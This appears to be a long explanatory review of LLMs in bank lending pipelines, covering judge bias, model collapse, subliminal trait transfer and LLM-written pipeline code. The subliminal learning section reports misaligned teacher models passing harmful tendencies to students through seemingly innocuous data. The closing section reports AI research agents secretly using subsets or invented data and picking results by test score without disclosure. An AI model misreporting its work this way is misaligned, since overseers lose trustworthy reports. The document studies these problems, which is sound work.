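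Model judges also tend to reward length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), an answer twice as long as another ranked about 1.3 places higher out of eight, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Some of the longer answers may have been better. But a bank that used a model judge to compare summaries of applicants' letters might end up with a component that writes long summaries, which busy loan officers would only skim.

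### Do judges favour their own answers?

*Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own output higher than the output deserves. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may be the best, in which case the model is right to rank them first.

Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 real questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. The researchers calculated

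self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did on average, by a mean of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was 0.5 to 0.6 places.

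Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that question difficulty explains most earlier evidence for self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard and may be guessing when it grades the answers. It will then often vote for its own wrong answer, but just as often as it would vote for a wrong answer from another source.

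They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much the judge's vote changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On a set of hard maths problems, one Llama model gave its own wrong answers an average 33% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. But on a general knowledge test, the largest Qwen model still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points.

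Guessing could also explain the medical results for the weakest models. If the other judges rank a model's answers seventh out of eight and the model ranks answers almost at random, it will place its own nearer the middle on average, which would look like favouritism. But guessing would push a strong model's answers down. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers by a wide margin and still ranked them about one place higher than the other judges did. Guessing would hardly have moved GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, which were close to the middle, yet the model ranked them nearly three places higher than the other judges did.

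Some models, however, are biased against their own answers. Yang and colleagues matched each model's answers with others of about the same quality. They then compared how often the model chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer when none was its own. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. The method relies on two other LLMs to decide which answers are equally good, so any biases those two share would affect the results.

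Experiments that remove or add clues about authorship help explain why models favour their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ideas from a fixed list and then grade the selections. The ideas were already written, so the selections carried no trace of a model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But when they told a judge that a selection was its own, it scored the selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they attributed it to another model, whether or not the label was true.

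In the medical study, where the judges read full answers, the bias appeared when the answers were unlabelled, and naming the models weakened it slightly. Together, these results suggest that judges respond mostly to style or content that resembles their own, and don't need to recognise the author to do so. A model that has learned a false claim will both write it in its answers and mark it as correct when judging. This may be the more serious problem in medicine, but the study can't show how often it happened because doctors have not finished grading the answers.

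A bank can easily hide authorship from the judge. It can also reduce self-preference by asking the judge to compare two answers separately on accuracy, depth and three other criteria, and then taking the majority verdict. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the most biased models.

### Related models and panels of judges

Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose the bank distils one small payslip reader from supplier X's model and another from supplier Y's, then asks X's model which reader is better. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. The bias was stronger for smaller trained models and harder to detect on subjective questions. The bank might therefore choose the worse reader, even though the judge wrote none of the answers it graded.

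*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for grading and using it nowhere else in the pipeline. Another option is to use a panel of judges from different families and exclude the vote of any judge related to the model under test. Both require the bank to know which models its suppliers used, and a supplier may not say where its training data came from.

A panel also helps less if its members make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave 5,003 grading decisions to three inexpensive LLMs and to Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On criteria with several levels, such as a score from 1 to 5, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human graders. When Jev assigned a high probability to a wrong answer, the LLMs gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared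 with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors.

Some of this disagreement may reflect different standards. On essays by people learning English, the three LLMs gave the same grade as the human graders only 14% to 30% of the time, whereas a typical human grader matched the others 51% of the time. The LLMs marked too harshly. A bank could correct consistent harshness by comparing a sample of the LLM judge's grades with its clerks' grades.

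Human graders were not very consistent either. On four of the six sets of material where the comparison was possible, the LLM judges agreed with the human verdict at least as well as one human grader agreed with the rest. For work that people grade inconsistently, such as rating how interesting a reply is, replacing one grader with an LLM may therefore reduce grading quality only slightly. The reduction is larger if a bank replaces a whole group of graders with several similar LLMs, because combining people's grades corrects some individual errors that combining the LLMs' grades often would not.

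### How many human labels a judge can save

Judges are most useful for new models that nobody has tested yet. But those models may well be better than the judge, in which case its raw scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one new model corrects some of the judge's mistakes, a second corrects even more, and neither adds any of its own. The judge marks a new model down each time the model is right and the judge is wrong, so the better of the two gets the lower score.

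Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge would completely reverse the ranking of a whole series of improving models. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but when the researchers used a model that was 79% accurate to rank ten leading models, the ranking was still badly wrong. High accuracy does little to prevent such errors. A judge that grades 85% of each model's answers correctly could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Its ranking of two models is therefore certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, but competing models usually differ by a few points.

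Prediction-powered inference can remove the bias, but Dorner and colleagues also prove that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. This limit holds even if the judge grades millions of answers.

Suppose an LLM reads 10,000 payslips and gets 95% of the incomes right, so 500 are wrong. A judge then marks each income as right or wrong, and 95% of its verdicts are correct, so it also makes 500 mistakes. If it catches 400 of the wrong incomes, it misses 100, and its other 400 mistakes are correct incomes that it flags as wrong. Half of its 800 flags are therefore wrong.

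If the judge is exactly as accurate as the LLM, half of its flags are wrong. This is true however many errors it catches, because at that accuracy each extra error caught is matched by one more false alarm. If the judge is less accurate than the LLM, more than half of its flags are wrong.

Flags that are wrong half the time carry limited information about how often the LLM fails. Statisticians measure that information by the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. With unlimited free verdicts, *n* human labels become as useful as

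n / (1 − ρ²)

labels would be without a judge. In the example, ρ² is about 0.37, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,590. If the judge caught all 500 errors and raised 500 false alarms, they would be worth 1,900. As long as at least half of the flags are wrong, ρ² stays below one half and the total stays below 2,000.

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. A judge that marked every income as right would also be 95% accurate, but its verdicts would never vary, so the correlation would be zero and it would save nothing.

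The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. It also excludes judges that are wrong more often than chance, since their verdicts can be reversed. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. When Dorner and colleagues tried the method on real models, it rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, and did so only when a leading model graded much weaker ones.

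Relaxing any one of these assumptions may offer a way around the limit. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to get a more precise estimate. Human graders can also concentrate on the cases that are hardest for the judge, provided the analysis accounts for the uneven sampling.

A more promising approach is to make the judge more accurate than the model at the particular task, because the limit doesn't apply to such a judge. Grading can be easier than producing the answer, especially if the judge has information that the model lacked, such as the salary payments on an applicant's bank statements.

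The limit also applies only to measuring an error rate. A judge too weak to save much work there can still be good at finding individual mistakes. In the payslip example, a clerk checking only the 800 flagged payslips would correct 400 of the 500 wrong incomes with 8% of the effort of checking every payslip. The incomes of the other 100 applicants would stay wrong. The judge could miss many more errors if it is the same LLM that misread the payslips, or a closely related one.

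## Does training on generated data damage the next model?

When an LLM invents borrowers or acts as the teacher in distillation, it generates training data instead of labeling or grading data from the world, so the next model learns its faults directly. If that model then generates data for another one, the faults can build up. This rarely happens inside a single bank, but it happens on the web, where companies collect text to train new LLMs and some of that text was written by older ones. Researchers call the damage *model collapse*, although they use the term for several different problems.

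### The simplest case

Suppose a bank has the monthly incomes of 100 self-employed borrowers, drawn from a population with a mean of £3,000 and a standard deviation of £1,000. The bank fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to these incomes. The curve is defined by its mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation). The bank then discards the real incomes, draws 100 artificial ones from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

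The average of 100 random incomes is never exactly right. Its expected squared error is the variance divided by the number of incomes, here 1,000,000 / 100 = 10,000, which means a typical error of about £100. The invented incomes centre on this slightly wrong mean, so the next round adds a new error to the old one. With *n* incomes per round and an original variance of σ², after *t* rounds

expected squared drift of the mean = t × σ² / n

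After 25 rounds, the typical drift is √(25 × 10,000) = £500. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes this as a random walk. Each round moves the mean a step in a random direction, and without real data nothing pulls it back.

Meanwhile, the variance tends to zero, even though each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages exactly 1. This happens because a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. With 100 incomes per round, the standard deviation typically falls from £1,000 to about £600 after 100 rounds and to about £80 after 500. By then, the self-employed people the bank generates would all earn nearly the same.

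Once the variance is tiny, the mean barely moves, so in most runs the drift eventually stops. The expected drift still grows without limit because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. The average error and the loss of variety are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

Categories can disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. Suppose one borrower in 500 works on a fishing boat, and a model that has learned these proportions perfectly generates 1,000 borrowers. On average two of them will work on fishing boats, but there is a 13.5% chance that none will. A model trained on a batch without any such borrowers cannot bring them back. If each new model learns only from the last one's 1,000 borrowers, there is a just over 50% chance that they will have disappeared after five rounds.

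That calculation assumes that the model generates each type of borrower as often as it should. LLMs often run at a temperature below 1, which favours common outputs. If a single text fragment decides whether an invented borrower has irregular pay, and the model gives that fragment a probability of 2%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.98²) = 0.04%

In one round, irregular pay has gone from one borrower in 50 to about one in 2,400.

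### The 2024 experiments on language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that the variance tends to zero in the Gaussian case, and distinguished early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original data.

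They also tested a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. In one version they kept none of the original articles after the first round, and in another they mixed a random 10% of them back in each round.

When each model was trained on text generated by the one before it, later models wrote more of what the original model considered likely, but they also produced some text that it would never have written. In one example, the models were given a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model trained on generated text mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when 10% of the original articles were kept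 in the training data.

The experiment showed that the problem could occur in language models, but under harsh conditions. The version with the worst results discarded all the real data, and the researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations, which discourages variety. Even then, the model did not become useless. According to a later analysis, *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the model's error on real text rose at first, then fell and settled at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

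### Keeping the real data

The web data used to train an LLM is still available after training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two setups, one in which each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data and one in which it is added to all the earlier data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, the error on test stories rose with every round. When the new stories were added to the existing data instead, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data did not fully explain this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data but generated more of it each round.

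They also derived the error for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Each model generates answers with some random noise, and the next model learns from them. With *d* inputs, *T* examples per round and noise variance σ², the error after *n* rounds is

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

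The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement gives 100 times the error of the first model, and accumulation gives 1.63 times. Accumulation adds less error because round *i* contributes only 1/i of the accumulated data. Its noise therefore shifts the weights by 1/i as much, and squaring that shift gives 1/i². The limit holds even though the share of real data approaches zero.

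Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories, so the experiment started with unusually uniform text. The formula also assumes that every round adds the same amount of synthetic data and that errors in the generated answers are random rather than consistently in one direction. Even when the error is bounded, accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on the real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out.

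The image experiments give the most direct evidence of how training on generated data affects the depiction of unusual people. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of models to generate faces. When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, the faces all ended up looking alike. When the output was added to the earlier data, the models kept major differences such as gender but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses and accessories, and their error rose slowly.

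Generating more data in each round also helps. In the Gaussian case, if the variance is known and the bank doubles the number of invented incomes every round, the total squared error of the mean is at most twice that of the first estimate, according to Xu and colleagues' formula, however many rounds follow. Doubling the data each round takes little computation for invented incomes but a lot for a large model trained on text. Ott (2025) proves more generally in *Context Collapse* that such simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in the training set.

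A bank, for example, should keep its real loan records and add synthetic ones to them. If it deleted old customer files to protect privacy and kept only synthetic versions, it would recreate the conditions of the experiments with the most alarming results.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Other definitions refer to vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of made-up data.

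These differences explain some of the disagreement. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that resembled how companies train leading LLMs, with growing datasets, better filtering and real data kept in the collection. They concluded that error would not rise catastrophically or without limit. They also considered how long collapse would take. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the number of rounds before only one type of data remains is proportional to the number of data points multiplied by a measure of their variety. For all the public text on the web,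 that would mean trillions of generations of models.

This reassurance doesn't extend to everything a bank might do. The web contains something like a quadrillion text fragments, whereas a bank may have a few thousand loans of a given type. Some kinds of damage also happen much faster. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that image generators trained repeatedly on their own output began copying their training images instead of making new ones. This happened after several rounds in a series that started with about 33,000 photographs, and in the first round in one that started with 1,024.

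Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare but real cases will be lost, but think it is unclear how many and how quickly. They add that the harm often falls on particular groups of people. Someone can therefore reject the claim that model collapse will be catastrophic and still take its effect on minorities seriously.

### Can 1% of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that if a constant share of the training data is synthetic, even just 1%, adding more data can stop improving the model.

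A simplified example shows why. Suppose each missed payment really raises the risk of default by 6 percentage points, but among an LLM's invented borrowers it raises the risk by 10 points. A regression trained on a mixture learns roughly the weighted average of the two. If 10% of the borrowers are invented, it learns

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 points

A million more borrowers in the same proportions would only make the model more certain of 6.4. The effect is off by the synthetic share *p* times the mismatch between real and synthetic data, and the squared error is therefore

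error that more data cannot remove ≈ p² × (mismatch)²

This is a simple version of the formula that Dohmatob and colleagues derived for models with many inputs.

The remaining error scales with the square of the synthetic share. If the share is 50%, the error is 25% of what it would be with synthetic data alone. At 10% it is 1%, and at 1% it is 0.01%. The headline claim about 1% is correct, but the damage at that level would usually be too small to notice unless the synthetic data were extremely poor or the real data so plentiful that all other errors had nearly vanished.

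This result is compatible with the bound for accumulated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied random errors, which average out, while Dohmatob and colleagues studied a consistent difference between real and synthetic data, which remains. Dohmatob and colleagues also used "collapse" to mean that extra data stop helping, not that the model keeps getting worse. The consistent difference is the greater concern for a bank because it can arise in a single round.

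A theoretical analysis found that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data are poor. Beyond a certain size relative to the amount of data, however, larger models may degrade less, although the problem doesn't disappear. Experiments with small language models and image classifiers supported the theory.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that the remaining error persists under stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most modern training, and attributes it to mixing real and synthetic examples. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), enough human data can prevent collapse, but small fixed shares appear insufficient and researchers do not yet know how much is enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models are more fragile when their synthetic data come from a few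 sources instead of many, which gives banks another reason not to depend on a single LLM.

Collapse is irreversible in a chain of models that has lost its real data, because later models have nothing from which to relearn what is missing. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as generally irreversible, but a developer who kept the original data can reverse it by training again.

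### What this means for unusual applicants

Banks have the strongest reason to generate borrower records when they have few real ones of a certain kind. But the LLM also has the least information about those borrowers. Given ten real records from fishing crews, it may fill the gaps with patterns common among employees in general and give the generated crew members steady monthly pay.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 real loan records, including 100 for fishing crews, and adds 40,000 generated ones. Only 40 of the generated records are for fishing crews, and all 40 show regular incomes. Fishing crews' share of the training data falls from 1% to 0.28%, and over a quarter of their records are now misleading. The bank has followed the advice to keep its real data, but the 100 accurate records now have much less influence. Its classifier may treat three months without pay as a sign of unemployment,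 even though that is normal for fishing crews in winter.

The average results would hardly show this. If the classifier's error rate for fishing crews rose from 10% to 40%, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. In a test on 1,000 random loans, the bank would expect four mistakes on fishing crews instead of one. If the LLM also generated the test cases, the test might include only one fishing crew member, with a regular salary.

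The model would mistakenly refuse some people who could have repaid. It would also approve loans to some who couldn't, because a model that treats pay as steady may predict that a good month will continue. If the LLM also labels which invented borrowers default, its labelling errors add to the problem.

The research gives little idea of how often this happens in practice. None of these experiments followed loan applicants, and most measured average error or the variety of the output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines the neglected question of whether repeated training on generated biographies strengthens or weakens social bias. A bank could check for the loss of rare cases more directly by counting each type of borrower before and after adding synthetic data, although this works only for the types it thinks to count.

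### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Model collapse involves errors that someone could, in principle, see in the data. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. This can happen in a single round of training without the student getting worse at its task.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through generated data that appears unrelated to it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer containing anything but numbers and basic punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this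 training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers generated without the owl instruction had no such effect.

More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained the larger GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, because such training was already known to make models give harmful answers on other subjects. They had this teacher produce numbers and removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

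In a more realistic test, the same teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The researchers discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only those that had correct answers and that another LLM judged harmless. The student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, and some of these recommended murder.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably influence Qwen, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and an OpenAI developer reportedly said they shared a starting point. If the numbers had contained a hidden reference to owls that any model could learn, models with different starting points should have learned it too. Showing a model the same numbers in its prompt, without training on them, also had no effect.

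Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transmission is to be expected. In simplified form, the argument starts with a teacher and a student that have identical weights. The teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, which gives it the trait. On any input, this shifts its output by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's new output, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two movements is

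Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, its table J would be different and the argument would fail. But the theorem covers only one small step and doesn't show that the trait will be strong enough to matter after thousands of steps.

A bank's risk is limited because the traits pass only between models that share a base model. A logistic regression trained on an LLM's invented borrowers shares no weights with the LLM, so it can't acquire traits this way, though it can learn any bias visible in the data. The bank would be more exposed if it took an open LLM that an outside firm had modified, used it to produce thousands of worked payslip examples, and trained a fresh copy of the same LLM on them. The copy might acquire an unwanted trait even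 if the bank had checked that every example was correct.

### How robust is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of training. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA, a cheaper and very common method, leaves each original table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

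W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Training fills in the narrow tables B and A, and α controls the size of the correction. The *rank* r is the tables' width, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

Nief and colleagues trained open models, mainly versions of Qwen and Google's Gemma, on numbers generated by teacher models that had a favourite animal. In Qwen, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened or disappeared at ranks well below or above the best one, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that a student with enough freedom can learn the pattern of numbers directly, while a more restricted student reproduces the pattern by partly adopting the teacher's preference.

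The introduction at the start of the prompt also mattered. One student that had learned a preference for wolves named them 50% of the time when its prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, and 13% of the time with no introduction. The untrained model named them 9% of the time. When the researchers applied the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the introduction, most of the effect for cats and eagles remained.

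Subliminal learning looks fragile in these results, but it could still do harm. The effect was very strong with the right settings. One student mentioned wolves 98% of the time when both training and testing used an introduction that called the model ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues also found the effect for several animals that had shown none in Cloud and colleagues' tests on Qwen. LoRA is also the method a bank would probably choose to adapt an open LLM on a limited budget.

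Other teams have also found an uneven effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in open models but found it nearly absent in one of the three tested. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama models hardly changed after training. Yet a search method could roughly reconstruct the teacher's secret instruction from the numbers, even when students had not learned the preference. A trace of the instruction therefore seems to be in the data, and the student's training determines whether it has any effect.

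A test for only the teacher's trait may miss related changes in the student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, and measured how much more likely students became to name each one. In 75% of 900 cases, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. The gains were relative, so the preference that gained the most could still be rare in the student's answers.

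The results for commercial models remain unexplained. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects when they trained GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. The results might have the same cause as those in open models if the service used LoRA, but LoRA can't be the whole explanation if it used full fine-tuning. Outsiders can no longer repeat the original experiments because OpenAI has withdrawn fine-tuning for GPT-4.1. Zhao and Zhong leave closed models to future work. It is also unclear whether complicated traits, such as a tendency to distrust certain applicants, would pass to the next model as easily as a preference for a particular animal.

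### Filtering and provenance

Filters can remove badly formed examples, duplicates and obvious errors from synthetic data, but they can also worsen the loss of rare cases. A filter that rejects any invented borrower with three months of zero income will catch some hallucinations, but it will also delete every realistic fishing crew member with that income pattern. Shi and colleagues instead chose the most varied images for the next round of training, which slowed the decline. In loan data, this approach could favour impossible borrowers as well as unusual ones, so somebody would still have to tell them apart.

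A different task is to find generated text in a collection of unknown origin. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection by how far it is from typical text written before generative AI became common. The score is based on vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is.

The score could rank collections by how much generated text they contained, even when that text came from previously unseen models. But legal, medical and computer text is naturally repetitive, and a simple cut-off produced four times as many false alarms as intended until the researchers improved it. A bank's loan files are also repetitive. In a small follow-up test, the generated text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so it remains unclear whether removing it would help. Removing more text than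 the generated share risked harm.

Some developers embed hidden marks, called watermarks, in generated text or images so that others can recognise and exclude this material. This works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates. Watermarks and detectors would not necessarily reveal a subliminal trait in text that the bank already knows is synthetic. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report early evidence that such traits may be detectable. When they gave the teacher a preference by adjusting its internal activity, the changes that the teacher's data would make to a student's weights correlated with that adjustment. An auditor might be able to measure this before training, but would need access to the model's weights.

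Recording where data came from (their *provenance*) is much easier than working it out later. Cloud and colleagues want safety evaluations to cover the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. Besides logging the LLM's version, settings and prompts, the bank could store the real records the LLM used to invent each borrower. If the bank later discovered that an LLM had given every fishing crew a steady salary, it could remove those rows and retrain. For distillation, the bank should also record the base models of the teacher and the student, and use a different base model for each if it can.

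Provenance also lets the bank keep synthetic data out of its tests. It can train one classifier with the invented borrowers and another without them, then compare the two on real loans with recorded outcomes. This comparison is difficult for rare groups. If the bank tested both classifiers on all 100 of its loans to fishing crews, and one made 10 mistakes and the other 20, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. The bank would also have no real loans to fishing crews left for training.

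## How reliable are generative models that write pipeline code and report results?

Testing two classifiers on real loans is useful only if the test code is correct. At many banks, an LLM now writes some of that code and may also write the scripts that build the training table and the summary that the risk committee reads.

### Why faulty code runs without complaint

The output of a training script can't be checked against an answer worked out by hand, as a loan interest calculation can, because nobody knows in advance how much weight a credit classifier should give missed payments. Training also runs on almost any table of numbers. If a script attaches the wrong credit file to a tenth of the applicants, or mixes monthly and annual incomes, the algorithm still finds weights and the classifier still returns a number between 0 and 1.

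Most of these mistakes lower the test score, which gives an engineer a reason to look for them. Mistakes that raise the score are more dangerous because they look like progress. A person or an LLM that keeps changing a script until the score improves will tend to leave them in.

The best-known mistake of this kind is *data leakage*, in which a model is trained or tested with information it won't have when it makes real decisions. People made this mistake long before LLMs wrote code. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, used antibiotic prescriptions to predict an infection that doctors had already spotted.

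### A column from the future

Suppose the bank asks an LLM to build a training table from its customer database. The LLM's script joins each past loan to its account record, which includes a "recovery fee" column. The bank charges this fee when it passes a debt to its collections team. The fee appears on 95% of the loans that defaulted and on 1% of the repaid loans, usually where the borrower fell behind and later caught up.

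The classifier learns to refuse nearly every loan with a fee and approve nearly every loan without one. In a test on 10,000 past loans, 1,000 of which defaulted, it correctly classifies 950 of the defaults and 8,910 of the repaid loans, for an accuracy of 98.6%. Holding back test loans doesn't reveal the problem, because the same script put the fee into both the training and test data.

A new applicant has no recovery fee, because the loan doesn't exist yet. But the absence of a fee was 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8 times as common among good borrowers as among defaulters, so the classifier treats it as strong evidence that the applicant is safe. If the fee is equally informative for every kind of borrower, training lowers the constant in the bank's formula by the natural logarithm of 19.8, which is about 3:

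z = −6 + 2 × (share of income going to debts) + 0.5 × (missed payments) + 7.5 × (recovery fee)

The table shows what happens to applicants who earn £3,000 a month and pay £1,200 of it towards debts.

| Applicant | Default probability, correct formula | Default probability, with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 10% | 0.5% |
| One missed payment | 15.4% | 0.9% |
| Two missed payments | 23% | 1.5% |
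| No missed payments, but a fee on an earlier loan | 10% | 91% |

With a 15% cut-off, the bank should refuse such an applicant after one missed payment, but it now does so only after seven. It lends to people whose real risk of default is as high as 78% and refuses a reliable returning customer because of an old fee.

Staff would probably notice this leak within days, since the approval rate would jump to nearly 100%. An analyst who read the weights would also question the 7.5. A smaller leak is harder to find. Suppose the script counts missed payments up to today instead of up to the date of the application. The count for a defaulted loan then includes the payments the borrower missed before defaulting. The column has a sensible name, every new applicant has a value in it, and the approval rate may hardly change. But an applicant with one missed payment can look safe compared with defaulters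 who have four or five.

If the database stores the date of each entry, a script could remove every value recorded after the lending decision. But the earlier values are lost if staff overwrite them.

### Tests of AI research systems

The closest measurements of such errors come from tests of systems that carry out whole machine learning studies, from idea to finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that no LLM could have seen in training. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

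To detect leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 still exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, scoring 97% or more in four of them. In these runs it often used a small sample of the data or made up a new dataset, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either case. A bank's LLM would make a similar mistake if it tested a classifier on 200 convenient loans and reported the result as if it had used all 10,000.

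Both systems also let test results influence which experiment they reported. Developers normally compare versions of a model on a separate *validation set* and use the test set once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

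This inflates results even if every individual score is correct. Suppose an LLM trains 20 versions of the loan classifier, all with a true accuracy of 85%, and tests each on 1,000 loans. Chance moves each score by about

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) = 1.1 percentage points

If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 87% on average. A committee that sees only this score will think the classifier has improved when it hasn't. This score is inflated less if the versions tend to misclassify the same loans.

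The choice of test data can also make a method look better than it is. When Luo and colleagues listed the best previous score for each of 20 datasets, The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when they left the scores out. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't favour good results.

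These findings are a limited guide to loan software. The study covered two systems running on LLMs that are now old. Some of the faults came from the surrounding software, which passed test scores to the step that chose what to report, so a better LLM might not fix them. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show that people leak data less often.

### Better experiments, but weak judgement about noise

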